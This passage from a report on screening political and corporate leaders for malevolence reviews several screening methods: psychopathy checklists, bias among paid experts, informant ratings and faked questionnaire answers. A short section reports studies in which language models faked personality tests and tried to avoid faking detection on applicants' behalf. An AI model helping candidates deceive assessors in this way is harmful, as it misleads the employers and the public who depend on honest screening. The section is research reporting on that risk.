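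An interview also gives a skilled manipulator a chance to influence the rater. Olver and colleagues cite an argument that PCL-R scores may be more accurate when raters rely on extensive files alone. They also cite a study of jail detainees in which men with moderate to high Factor 1 scores were better at concealing antisocial behaviour and lowering their scores on several risk instruments. A rater who distrusts an interview with a prisoner can use an extensive official file instead, but an executive may have only a CV, some flattering press coverage and references from people he chose.

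### What happens when one side pays

Opposing experts may disagree because payment biases them, but lawyers also choose experts who suit their case, so disagreement alone doesn't prove bias. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues separated the two explanations in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) by deceiving 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists.

Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes an experiment in which researchers offered experts free training in the PCL-R and the Static-99, a more mechanical checklist for sex offenders. In return, the experts agreed to come back and score case files for $100 each. Of the 118 who signed up, 108 returned three weeks later. A lawyer spoke to each of them for 15 minutes about a large review of sex offenders whom a state might detain. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half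 that he worked for the defence. All of them then scored the same three files, and some scored a fourth. Only four guessed that the job was an experiment.

In all three main cases, prosecution experts gave average PCL-R scores about 3 points higher than defence experts did. Across all possible pairs of opposing experts, the prosecution's score was more than 6 points higher in 29 per cent of pairs, although ordinary error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3 per cent. The bias was smaller on the Static-99, probably because it leaves less room for judgement. The largest effect in the study was 0.85 standard deviations.

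The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert was biased. Those who were biased were not necessarily dishonest. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that being hired can make experts feel part of a team and draw their attention to evidence that helps it. Experience made no difference in the experiment. When Murrie later asked participants who was most vulnerable to the bias, the older and younger experts each named the other group.

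The experiment may understate the problem in real cases, where the contact lasts much longer than 15 minutes. In the American detention trials, prosecution experts scored people at about 24 on average, while defence experts scored the same people at about 18. Experts also choose their clients. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) asked 206 forensic psychologists whose referrals they would accept in death-penalty cases. About 9 per cent would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution, and they tended to oppose the death penalty strongly. Psychologists who volunteer to screen politicians might also hold stronger views about politicians than those who decline.

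In vetting, only the board or government would pay for an assessor. The assessor may drift towards lower scores if the board already has a favourite, or towards higher ones if the government wants to discredit an opponent. A 3-point drop would move a candidate from 26 to 23, below the lower cut-off. In court, the other side can hire its own expert and expose the difference, but a candidate for chief executive may never see the score, and shareholders won't.

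At a minimum, two assessors should score each candidate separately, and neither should know whom the client prefers. Palo Alto University recommends hiding the source of the referral during the initial scoring where possible, and suggests that experts compare the average scores they give for different kinds of client. Assessors can compare their averages in any setting, but hiding the client is difficult when the candidate is famous.

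### What the scores predict

Studies of prediction often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who later became violent scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of .50 is no better than chance, and Olver and colleagues call .56 small, .64 medium and .71 large.

PCL-R scores usually predict violence modestly, with most of the predictive power coming from Factor 2. Olver and colleagues cite pooled studies in which violence in prisons and hospitals correlated .12 with Factor 1 and .22 with Factor 2. The pattern is similar after release. Schmid and colleagues describe a study of 153 Argentine men in which the lifestyle and antisocial facets predicted violent reoffending with AUCs of .61 and .64, compared with only .51 and .53 for the interpersonal and affective facets. In *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance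 of Working Alliance in a Sexual Offense Treatment Program*, Olver, Stockdale and Riemer (2023) followed 317 Canadian men for an average of about 10 years after release. PCL-R scores improved the prediction of violent reoffending even after the researchers accounted for the men's assessed risk and progress in treatment.

Two prison studies show how much the results vary:

| Study and outcome | Total score | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
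|---|---|---|---|
| Schmid and colleagues, 114 men in Mexico: physical aggression | .74 | .58 | .74 |
| Endrass and colleagues, 113 men in Switzerland: physical aggression | .61 | .61 | .61 |
| Endrass and colleagues, 113 men in Switzerland: verbal aggression | .70 | .69 | .67 |

The Mexican result is stronger, but only 24 of the men were violent during the three months of follow-up, and none caused a serious injury. The plausible range for the total score's AUC is .63 to .85. The men's average PCL-R score was only 14, and just one scored above 30, so the study provides almost no information about people above the usual cut-off. Factor 1 did have some predictive value. When the researchers analysed all four facets together, men with higher interpersonal scores were more likely to be violent, but the affective facet added nothing.

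In the Swiss prison, none of the scores reliably predicted physical aggression. The total score and Factor 1 predicted threats and gross verbal abuse, but the result for Factor 2 was not statistically significant. Endrass and colleagues suggest that psychopathy may matter more for planned violence, which was rare there. Of the 28 violent men whose motives they could classify, only 3 had attacked without a preceding quarrel. The prison was also closely supervised. For a board, the finding on verbal aggression may be more relevant, because executives are more likely to threaten people than to attack them physically.

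Olver and colleagues found that Factor 1 predicted disciplinary reports among the 385 maximum-security prisoners, while Factor 2 did not. But their statistical model also included earlier violence and conduct problems in youth, which overlap with Factor 2 and leave less variation for it to explain.

That overlap is a problem for using these figures outside prison. Factor 2 records earlier misconduct, and people who have often broken rules are likely to break them again. An executive with no known misconduct gets a low score on Factor 2, the best predictor, whether he is harmless or has never been caught.

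### The dispute over death sentences

In several American states, jurors choosing between a death sentence and life imprisonment consider whether the defendant would be dangerous in the future. Prosecutors have used high PCL-R scores to argue that he would. In January 2020, DeMatteo, Hart, Heilbrun and ten other forensic psychologists, including Murrie and Boccaccini, opposed this practice in *Statement of Concerned Experts on the Use of the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised*. They concluded that the PCL-R "cannot and should not be used" to predict serious violence in prison with any reasonable precision, especially in life-and-death decisions. They also warned that unreliable scores could prejudice a jury.

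Olver and colleagues replied that the critics had read the literature selectively. One co-author was Hare, who receives royalties from PCL-R sales. The group complained that the statement never clearly defined "serious" violence or specified how accurate a test must be. They pooled newer studies and found close to medium effects, about as large as those of instruments designed specifically to assess violence risk. They also cited field studies that found good agreement between raters, and objected that the critics had judged reliability by the strictest available guidelines.

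The two sides were partly answering different questions. Olver and colleagues showed that prisoners with high scores are, on average, more violent than those with low scores. But a jury has to decide whether one man will be violent, and serious violence in prison is uncommon. In a Texan study that Olver and colleagues cite, 2.4 per cent of 1,659 convicted killers committed an assault causing serious injury over an average of 22 months. They acknowledge that most predictions of physical violence in institutions will be wrong, and they oppose making categorical predictions from any single instrument. The critics' case against using a PCL-R score to justify an execution is stronger than the case for it.

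DeMatteo and colleagues defended their "cannot and should not" conclusion in *Death Is Different* (2020), and Hare's side replied in *The PCL-R and Capital Sentencing* that it was debatable and needed research in real cases. A board that rejects a candidate does far less harm than a jury that sentences someone to death, so it could reasonably accept weaker evidence. But it would have even less evidence than the jury, because the disputed studies involved prisoners rather than candidates.

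### Using the method outside prison

The procedure itself transfers fairly well to vetting political leaders and AI developers. An assessor can read records before an interview, check what a candidate says against them, and rate charm, lying, remorse and callousness using fixed definitions. This is better than relying on directors' informal impressions.

The PCL-R's cut-offs for prisoners are unsuitable for screening leaders. A score of 30 marks an extreme group among prisoners, but a callous executive with good self-control cannot reach it. A board could look only at the 16 points for personality (Factor 1), but no study described here has shown which score on that scale predicts harm by executives or ministers. Palo Alto University reports that Factor 1 scores are also less reliable than Factor 2 scores and predict reoffending less well, yet tend to have a disproportionate influence on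 decision-makers. Some researchers have suggested that experts in court should leave Factor 1 scores out of their reports unless they have a compelling reason to include them.

A board also cannot assume that its assessors will reach the .87 agreement found in research. That figure is an intraclass correlation, which depends on how much the people assessed differ from one another as well as on how carefully the raters work. In a group like Babiak's managers, most of whom scored close to 0, an error of 2 points could put candidates in the wrong order, though it would not hide someone who scored 28. Before using the PCL-R, a company should have pairs of assessors score its own managers independently and measure how well they agree on each facet.

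The Swiss results on threats and verbal abuse are a reason to test whether the scores also predict bullying by executives. But those results come from men in prison, where staff watched for misconduct and recorded it. Executives often control what their company records about them, so an assessor who relies on the official file may miss what former subordinates know.

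## Asking people who know the candidate

An informant report is a rating of a person by someone who knows them. It can cover conduct that never entered a company's files, such as threats that only an assistant heard. But the assistant must have recognised them as threats and be willing to describe them, and a powerful candidate can interfere with both.

### What other people can see

According to *What is malevolence?*, people with strong dark traits tend to conceal them, and some don't fully recognise them. The essay cites research in which people had at least partial insight into their dark traits, contrary to Cleckley's earlier claim that psychopaths cannot see themselves as others do. Narcissists may deceive themselves more thoroughly. A narcissist who mistreats his colleagues may sincerely believe that only he can save the world and that they are in the way. Ratings from people who know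 the candidate can help with both concealment and self-deception, because they don't depend on the candidate's honesty or self-knowledge.

The psychologist Simine Vazire developed a model of who judges which traits best. It predicts that people judge themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as anxiety, and that others judge better on evaluative traits, the ones people badly want to have or to lack. Vazire (2010) tested the model in *Who Knows What About a Person?* with 165 people, each rated by four friends and up to four strangers. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reports that people judged their own anxiety best, that everyone judged talkativeness about equally well, and that close acquaintances did better on very desirable or undesirable traits. Close acquaintances often rated people more favorably than people rated themselves,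 but they still ranked them realistically. Because most friends will be generous, an assessor should compare a friend's rating of one candidate with friends' ratings of other candidates.

WashU's *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) lists intelligence, attractiveness and creativity as evaluative traits. Callousness is harder to judge because it is partly internal. Nobody can see an absence of guilt, only what a person says and does. In replies to commentators published by the National Humanities Center (2010), Vazire writes that traits that are both internal and evaluative are hard for strangers or even friends to detect, and that people very close to the person are probably the best judges.

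*The Social Salience of Students’ Sub clinical Psychopathic Personality* tested whether new acquaintances notice psychopathic traits. During orientation, 101 undergraduates judged one another in groups. They could detect boldness and disinhibition but not meanness, the trait closest to callousness. Yet only meanness was notably linked to not wanting someone as a friend. The students may have sensed something off-putting that they could not name. Asking former colleagues whether they would work for a candidate again might therefore reveal more than asking them to rate how callous the candidate is.

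### How accurate the ratings are

*An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combines 263 samples totalling more than 44,000 people. It uses a model by the psychologist David Funder, in which an accurate judgement takes four steps. The person must do something that expresses the trait, where the observer can perceive it, and the observer must notice it and interpret it correctly. If a minister humiliates a junior official behind a closed door, the prime minister has no chance to see it, and a secretary who hears shouting may put it down to a bad day.

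The table gives average correlations between people's ratings of themselves and one other person's rating of them. Low agreeableness is the closest trait shown to malevolence, but it is a rough substitute because Connelly and Ones excluded studies that measured only abnormal traits.

| Who gives the rating | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
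| Family | .37 | .42 | .43 | .48 |
| Friends | .29 | .38 | .33 | .40 |
| Work colleagues | .23 | .18 | .14 | .24 |
| Strangers | .09 | .13 | .08 | .22 |

Colleagues judged most traits only slightly better than strangers did, though the gap was wider for agreeableness. Connelly and Ones conclude that intimacy matters much more than how often people meet. Spouses' ratings matched self-ratings better than parents' did, although parents have usually known the person longest. Private access may also help without friendship. In one study they describe, new roommates' ratings after two weeks matched self-ratings about as poorly as colleagues' did for most traits. After 15 weeks, they matched about as well as friends' or relatives' did, and how well the roommates got on made no difference. A driver or travelling assistant might therefore know more about an executive than a director who has sat through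 years of meetings with him.

Agreement with self-ratings is a poor test of accuracy when the candidate has something to hide. If a cruel man rates himself as kind, an informant who correctly rates him as cruel will count as inaccurate. A better test is whether the ratings predict an outcome that neither the candidate nor the informant reported. One other person's rating of conscientiousness correlated .41 with academic achievement, compared with .25 and .18 for self-ratings in two earlier reviews. Others' ratings also predicted job performance better than self-ratings did. Colleagues' familiarity with the work doesn't fully explain this. Connelly and Hülsheger (2012), in *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality?*, collected 291 ratings of 97 people and found the same advantage among acquaintances who knew them only outside work.

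Grades and job performance are poor measures of restraint in using power, so researchers could instead test whether ratings predict recorded failures. For example, Fiedler, Oltmanns and Turkheimer (2004) compared how well peer reports and self-reports predicted which US Air Force recruits would leave the service early. A company could similarly collect ratings of its managers and check whether the ratings predict bullying complaints that an independent investigator later upholds. The managers would have to be senior, because recruits have little power over the peers who rate them.

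### The instruments

Informant versions of dark-trait scales reword statements about oneself to describe someone else, so "I enjoy humiliating people" becomes "She enjoys humiliating people". In Boddy's charity study, two managers rated the chief executive on a ten-item informant scale. The B-Scan 360 is a workplace questionnaire on which colleagues rate a manager's psychopathic traits.

A 360-degree review collects ratings from a manager's superiors, peers and subordinates, and sometimes from clients. Most of these reviews cover management skills, so one designed for staff development may miss malevolence or even reward it. In Babiak's study, for instance, the more psychopathic managers received better ratings for communication, though worse ones overall. A review used for screening should include direct questions about intimidation, lying, taking credit for others' work and retaliation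 against critics.

There is little evidence about how well these instruments work with senior people. Of the 263 samples that Connelly and Ones combined, only one included ratings by subordinates and three included ratings by supervisors. Boddy's study covered one chief executive. Before buying an instrument, a board should ask the publisher for results from people of similar rank to the candidate, and for evidence that the scores predict something besides the raters' opinions.

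### Choosing the informants

If candidates choose their own informants, they will choose people who like them or owe them something. The assessor should instead get a list of everyone who worked closely with the candidate over the past ten years or so, and draw names from it at random. The candidate can suggest additions and explain any history of conflict, but should not be able to remove anyone. Althaus and Baumann also suggest using private investigators, who might find associates missing from the list.

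Former subordinates should make up a large share of the people interviewed. They have seen how the candidate treats people who can't harm him, and most no longer depend on him for their pay, whereas current allies may lose influence if he is rejected. People of equal rank can be misled because a manipulator has more to gain by impressing them. Althaus and Baumann quote President Truman's view that Stalin "could be depended upon", although they note that leaders sometimes say such things for political reasons. Some former subordinates have grudges, however, and in a small industry some may still need the candidate's goodwill.

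Spouses may be the best judges of a candidate's character, but they are rarely neutral. Security clearances can include interviews with current and former spouses, though few companies could justify doing the same.

The number of informants matters because any two often disagree. In *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, the correlation between informants was only .29 to .35 across the five main personality traits. Connelly and Ones report .29 for colleagues judging agreeableness. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* at .29, eight raters give a reliability of about .77 and ten about .80.

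More raters also make it easier to find mistreatment that only some people experienced. Suppose a manager has intimidated a quarter of his many former subordinates. If two are chosen at random, there is a 56 per cent chance that neither was intimidated. With eight, the chance that none was intimidated falls to about 10 per cent. Even eight may be too few if the people he intimidated are less willing to talk than the rest.

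Anonymity encourages frankness but makes allegations harder to check. If a rater writes "he threatened me in the Lisbon office in March", the assessor can investigate, but the candidate can probably tell who wrote it. Removing names also offers little protection when a report draws on only three subordinates, because the candidate can guess who said what. One solution is for an outside assessor to interview informants and withhold their names and identifying details from the board unless they consent to sharing them. The assessor can then tell the board how many people reported intimidation and whether other evidence supports their accounts.

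### What an average conceals

Imagine that eight people rate two candidates for chief executive on intimidation, from 1 (never) to 5 (often).

| Raters | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Board chair | 1 | 2 |
| Two fellow directors | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Major client | 1 | 2 |
| Two current subordinates | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Two former subordinates | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Average | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the board follows up only on candidates who average 3 or more, it will clear both A and B. But everyone finds B slightly sharp, while two people say that A often intimidated them. Using the median, a common remedy for extreme scores, makes A look better than B. If A had chosen the raters and left out the former subordinates, his average would have been 1.0.

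The reliability formula treats differences between raters as error. Some of them are, because people differ in how harshly they judge, and Connelly and Ones suggest that ratings of agreeableness depend partly on how much the rater likes the person. But if a candidate is polite to his superiors and cruel to his staff, the difference between their ratings is what the board most needs to know. Althaus and Baumann observe that some people thought Hitler, Mao and Stalin obviously malevolent while others saw them as almost messianic, so an average of those opinions would have been moderate.

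Disagreement does not prove malevolence either. Connelly and Ones describe a study in which researchers asked couples why one partner's self-description differed from the other's description of that partner. The most common reasons were that the two had understood a question differently or had different incidents in mind. The assessor should therefore ask each of A's raters what happened, when, and who else was there. The two former subordinates may have discussed their complaints with each other after losing their jobs, or one may have a financial dispute with A. If they worked in different departments, never met, and still describe similar threats, their accounts are much stronger evidence. The three board members and the client may never have seen A deal with someone who had no power over him, so their low scores do little to contradict the complaints. The current subordinates' scores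 are better evidence, unless fear explains them.

A sensible rule would require separate scores from superiors, peers, subordinates and former subordinates, and an inquiry after any specific report of serious misconduct, whatever the average score. The company should adopt the rule before it sees the results. Otherwise, directors who favour A can dismiss the two as outliers.

### Charm, fear and power

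In a 2024 online discussion of malevolence tests, one contributor dismissed 360-degree reviews, references and anonymous interviews with informants as too easy to manipulate. They argued that candidates with enough charm, intelligence and social skill can win over the people who rate them or threaten them into silence. Another contributor replied that malevolent people often struggle to avoid discovery and have to keep changing jobs or social circles. Their former colleagues know what they are like, so a review could at least catch the people whom others have already found out.

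The second contributor called this an anecdotal impression and acknowledged that nobody would know about malevolent people who were never discovered. The first accepted the point for people who are not yet powerful, but still worried that a charming narcissist's devoted followers might drown out the critics. Both could accept reviews as one source of evidence among several, provided that candidates cannot work out who criticised them and that the people reading the results know how narcissists divide opinion. They still disagree about how many of the most dangerous people leave such a trail. *What is malevolence?* notes that narcissists can seem especially charming and likeable on first meeting, which is some reason to doubt that malevolence always gets noticed.

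Power weakens the method at several of Funder's steps. A chief executive can control who sees him lose his temper more easily than a junior manager can. He can be charming in board meetings and leave the threats to a deputy, so the directors see little that would reveal his character. He can also dismiss critics, so the staff who remain are disproportionately people who admire him or have learned to keep quiet. People living under a dictator may be imprisoned for answering honestly.

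As a person gains power, the people rating him have more reason to fear him, so his ratings may improve even if his conduct gets worse. A glowing review of a chief executive by his own staff is weaker evidence than the same review of a new team leader. A critical review may be stronger evidence, because the critic took a risk, unless the critic is a rival who wants the job. Companies can reduce the problem by collecting ratings before each promotion and storing them where the person rated cannot access them. If a manager later becomes a candidate for chief executive, the board can read what people said about him when he had less power over them.

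## Using questionnaires and dealing with faked answers

A self-report questionnaire is cheap and takes a few minutes, and a candidate can't use charm to influence the scoring. Its weakness is that it relies entirely on the candidate's own answers.

### The main scales

Four scales are common in this research. Each asks people how strongly they agree with a set of statements. The sample items below are paraphrases, and the reliabilities are rough values from research samples.

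| Scale | Number of statements | Sample item | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Dark Triad | 27, nine each for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy | It is sensible to store up facts that could hurt someone later | .70 to .80 per trait |
| Short Dark Tetrad | 28, seven each for the same three traits and sadism | Seeing people fight gives me a thrill | .75 to .85 per trait |
| D scale | 70, 35 or 16, all for the D factor | Being nasty to people could never be fun (disagreeing raises the score) | About .90 for the 35-statement version |
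| Honesty-humility scale of the HEXACO | 16 or 10, depending on the version | I would turn down even an enormous bribe (disagreeing lowers the score) | .75 to .85 |

The HEXACO is a general personality questionnaire that measures six dimensions. One of them, honesty-humility, covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. People who score low on it tend to score high on the D factor.

Reliability here means internal consistency, or how closely a person's answers to different statements on one scale agree. On a scale with a reliability of .75, a single score has a standard error of about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), compared with about a third at .90. The D scale therefore has the smallest error of the four, but it gives only one overall score, while the Short Dark Tetrad scores sadism separately.

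High internal consistency doesn't show that people answered honestly, because someone who falsely denies every dark statement also answers consistently. According to *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, faking inflates the correlations between items and between scales. A questionnaire could therefore look more reliable among applicants than among anonymous volunteers while measuring the applicants' traits less well.

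### Why applicants answer differently

In the anonymous survey described earlier, about one person in six admitted wanting to make some people suffer. Applicants for a senior post know which answers look bad, and few would admit such a wish to an employer. *What is malevolence?* cites research in which people with strong dark traits disliked those traits less than other people did, but still rated them below the midpoint for likeability.

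People also tailor their answers to the job they are applying for. In one experiment, 398 online workers completed the HEXACO personality questionnaire for research. Three months later, the researchers invited them to compete for a real, well-paid job and told them it required a high level of perfectionism. The 201 who applied completed the questionnaire again, and this time the researchers observed faking on diligence. A candidate for a ministry could likewise work out that the selectors want integrity and answer accordingly.

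The evidence on callousness is more troubling. In another experiment, 81 male detainees answered empathy questionnaires twice, once honestly and once while trying to make a good impression. Their honest answers suggested that they understood other people's feelings but did not share them. When trying to impress, they easily faked high empathy.

A cut-off based on volunteers' answers is therefore likely to be wrong for applicants. If a company flags anyone who scores higher on callousness than 95 per cent of anonymous respondents, it may flag almost nobody, however callous its applicants are.

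### How far scores move

Researchers usually express faking as *d*, the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations. The table shows how much higher people score when they have a reason to look good. The first two columns of figures come from Viswesvaran and Ones (1999), who combined experiments in which researchers told people to fake. The last column comes from Birkeland and colleagues (2006), who compared real job applicants with people who were not applying. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) reports both sets of results.

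| Trait | Told to fake: same people tested twice | Told to fake: separate groups | Real applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Openness | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Extraversion | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Agreeableness | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The experiments show how far people can shift their scores, and the applicant studies estimate how far they shift them in practice. The applicant estimates are less certain because applicants may really differ from the comparison groups. They also vary, and ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026) gives higher ones, about 0.44 for extraversion and 0.59 for conscientiousness. None of these figures measures faking on a dark-trait scale, though agreeableness again comes closest. Its small shift among applicants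 is mildly reassuring, but most employers were probably not screening for cruelty.

An average shift can also hide large individual ones. *Faking Personality Assessment*, a paper by the test publisher Hogrefe, cites research in which 32 per cent of respondents admitted exaggerating their good traits on questionnaires. If about 30 per cent of applicants fake and the rest answer honestly, an average shift of 0.45 standard deviations means, by a rough calculation, that the fakers' scores shift by 1.5, which is enough to ruin a screen.

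Researchers disagree about how much faking matters in ordinary hiring. *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests* (Tett and Simonet, 2021) describes two camps on this question, and notes that dozens of studies show that people can fake and do so when the stakes are high. The recent evidence favours a middle position. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues) found that tests were consistently more valid when little depended on the result. *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (Dunlop, Xia and Anglim, 2025) concludes that faking lowers validity but that the tests still have some useful predictive power.

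That conclusion is good enough for a company choosing 50 sales staff, which can tolerate a few liars if the test improves its choices on average, but people screening for malevolence can tolerate far fewer.

### Applicants helped by language models

Faking used to take some skill, because a candidate had to work out what the employer wanted and how each statement related to it, but a language model can now do this for anyone. Hogrefe cites surveys in which 29 to 38 per cent of respondents said they were at least somewhat likely to use AI to complete recruitment assessments.

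*Can a computer outfake a human?* (Phillips and Robie, 2023) compared four AI systems, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Bard and Jasper, with people who were trying to fake their answers. Most of the systems matched or beat the humans on an ordinary questionnaire but did less well on a forced-choice one, which makes test-takers choose between equally attractive statements. According to Hogrefe, a second study by the same researchers found that models did poorly on more abstract qualities such as integrity. These models are now several generations old, so that finding offers little reassurance about a malevolence screen.

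Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025) got a more mixed result in *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* In two experiments, each comparing 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT, ChatGPT did not consistently fake better than the humans. The researchers also used two methods of detecting faking, and in one condition they warned both the humans and ChatGPT that such methods existed. The warning made little difference on the first method but removed the gap between ChatGPT and the humans on the second.

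An employer can prevent this kind of help by testing candidates in a supervised room without their devices, although candidates can still fake answers on their own. For online tests, Hogrefe suggests recording response times and how often a candidate switches browser tabs, but warns that neither is proof of faking.

### An invented example

Suppose an employer gives candidates a callousness questionnaire and flags anyone who scores above 1.5. In this invented example, ordinary candidates average 0, and malevolent candidates who answer honestly average 2. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

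| Situation | Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers honestly | 1.5 | 69% | 93% |
| Malevolent candidates lower their scores by 1.5 | 1.5 | 16% | 93% |
| Malevolent candidates lower their scores by 1.5 | 0 | 69% | 50% |
| Everyone lowers their score by 1.5 | 0 | 69% | 93% |

When the malevolent candidates fake their answers, their average score falls from 2 to 0.5, and the test misses 84 per cent of them. The employer may not notice, because the test still clears 93 per cent of ordinary candidates. The manual may still report a sensitivity of 69 per cent, if the publisher tested the questionnaire on volunteers.

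Lowering the cut-off to 0 would catch as many malevolent candidates as before, but it would also flag half of the ordinary ones. The lower cut-off would solve the problem completely if everyone faked by the same amount, but some people fake more than others. Help from language models would not usefully even out this difference, because if every candidate submitted a model's ideal answers, the scores would provide no information about any of them.

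### Trying to catch or correct faking

Many questionnaires include validity scales, which are extra items meant to show whether someone is answering carefully and honestly. The best known are in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long clinical questionnaire. Nuclear programmes have used it to screen staff, but using it in ordinary hiring raises legal problems. One MMPI scale counts how often people deny small faults that almost everyone has, and another measures subtler defensiveness. A very high score on either suggests that the person is trying to look better than they are.

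The MMPI's validity scales also have to detect people who exaggerate their problems, for example to avoid punishment. In *An Examination of the Association Between Psychopathy and Dissimulation*, Marion, Sellbom and colleagues asked whether people with strong psychopathic traits are better at escaping detection when they feign mental illness. Job applicants aim to hide their problems instead, so even if the scales caught feigned illness, that would not show that they can catch a callous person pretending to be kind.

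Hogrefe's review of similar scales in personnel selection is discouraging, even though the company sells personality tests. People who are stable, conscientious and agreeable tend to score high on scales meant to detect faking. Someone who claims never to have stolen anything may be telling the truth. Another technique is to ask people whether they have heard of various things, some of which do not exist, and count false claims of familiarity. This may penalise cleverer candidates, because false claims are somewhat more common among people with high cognitive ability. Hogrefe concludes that no existing method can establish with certainty that someone has faked.

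Statistical correction uses the validity scale to adjust the other scores. If a candidate seems to be describing themselves too favorably, the employer might raise their callousness score. Hogrefe cites studies in which such corrections did not meaningfully improve predictions of job performance, or made them worse. The correction may penalize a kind and scrupulous candidate who has few faults to admit, and it does not affect a skilled liar who passes the validity scale. *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* proposes a newer approach that uses response times to model faking, but a model that makes scores more accurate across a large group may still be wrong about one candidate.

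### Warning people not to fake

Employers can also warn candidates that they check answers and will disqualify anyone who lies. *Evaluation of warning strategies to reduce faking during military recruitment* (Feeney, Goffin and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which warnings reduced faking by 30 to 50 per cent, and others in which they reduced it by much less. In the invented example, halving the malevolent candidates' faking would raise sensitivity from 16 to about 40 per cent. This would be worth adding a paragraph of text for, but most of the malevolent candidates would still go undetected.

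Feeney and colleagues tested four warnings on 466 trainees in the Canadian Armed Forces. One was a standard warning. Another told the trainees that the test could detect faking, that recruiters might call their references, and that anyone suspected would have to defend their answers to an officer. A third stressed the later consequences for their careers. The last asked them to imagine a combat disaster caused by someone who had faked their way into the job.

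Only the threat of immediate checks had a significant effect. Trainees who read it scored 3.58 out of 5 on conscientiousness, compared with 3.77 in the group with no warning. They also gave about 8 of the most flattering answers available, compared with about 14 in the group with no warning and about 11 in the group with the standard warning. The difference between the threat and the standard warning in the number of these answers was not significant.

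The comparison is flawed because the warned trainees answered as if they were applying to join, while the group with no warning did not play that role and was asked to be as honest as possible. If they complied, their 14 flattering answers were mostly sincere, and the threat may have made other trainees more modest rather than more truthful. The researchers also assigned whole classes to each warning, and the results had no consequences for the trainees.

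The failure of the moral appeal is unsurprising for a malevolence screen, since callous people should care least about harming others by lying. Threatening to call references looks more promising, provided the employer really calls them. Even then, a warning may change scores without making them more useful. *Warning Against Faking*, a dissertation reporting three studies, did not find the expected chain of effects from warnings to more valid scores.

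### Making people choose

In a forced-choice questionnaire, people pick the statement that describes them best from two or more that sound equally good or equally bad. For example, a candidate might have to choose between "I lose my temper over small things" and "I forget promises I made to friends". Since neither answer is flattering, the candidate has less to gain by lying.

Screening requires comparing candidates with one another, which fully ipsative questionnaires don't allow. In these questionnaires, a higher score on one trait requires a lower score on another, so the results show only which of a person's own traits are strongest. A very callous candidate who is even more impulsive could score lower on callousness than a gentle candidate with no notable faults. Quasi-ipsative questionnaires loosen this link between scores enough to allow comparisons between people.

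Martínez and Salgado combined 82 samples totaling 106,266 people. The table compares their results for real applicants with the average from earlier research on ordinary questionnaires. A negative figure means applicants scored lower than the comparison group.

| Trait | Ordinary questionnaire | Quasi-ipsative | Ipsative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.37 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
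| Openness | 0.31 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Extraversion | 0.14 | −0.09 | 0.14 |
| Agreeableness | 0.17 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

Martínez and Salgado conclude that forced-choice questionnaires resist faking. The improvement is clear for emotional stability, but quasi-ipsative forced-choice questionnaires hardly reduced the shift in scores for conscientiousness, which employers value highly and applicants have most reason to fake. A few very large samples probably dominate some of these averages. For example, just five quasi-ipsative samples for agreeableness contained 87,627 people.

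The format might work less well for malevolence. Test designers would have to pair each cruel statement with an equally unattractive one unrelated to cruelty. That is feasible for mild callousness, but few ordinary faults sound as bad as enjoying someone's pain. Any gain in the table also depends on applicants caring about both statements, and an applicant who knows the employer is screening for cruelty will avoid the cruel one.

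### The exchange between McAuliffe and Harris

William McAuliffe wrote his doctorate on reducing the effect of impression management on measures of prosocial and antisocial traits. He began hoping that better behavioural tasks and analysis of free text would help a lot, and finished much more pessimistic. In the 2024 online discussion described earlier, he objected that measures that are harder to game are also much noisier, so questionnaires tend to be more useful for predictions about individuals despite their biases. He thought that a measure both accurate and hard to game might require intrusions such as collecting, without permission, everything a person had written online. He also denied that the problem was neglected, since psychologists had already put a lot of work into forced-choice tests and similar methods.

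Clare Diane Harris (not Jamie Harris) replied that she shared his pessimism about using questionnaires for screening, where she considered them worse than useless. She thought they could be useful in anonymous research on how dark traits relate to beliefs and behaviour. For screening, she wanted researchers to investigate measures that can't be manipulated and to combine several whose errors are unrelated. Such measures might be expensive, but only a few posts are powerful enough to need them.

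In the invented example, the questionnaire separates malevolent from ordinary candidates by only 0.5 standard deviations after faking. A test that nobody could fake would do better if it separated them by more than that, even if it were far noisier than a questionnaire answered honestly. If four such tests each separated the groups by 0.5 and their errors were unrelated, their average would separate them by 1.0, giving a sensitivity of about 31 per cent with specificity still at 93 per cent. Matching the honestly answered questionnaire would take 16 such tests.

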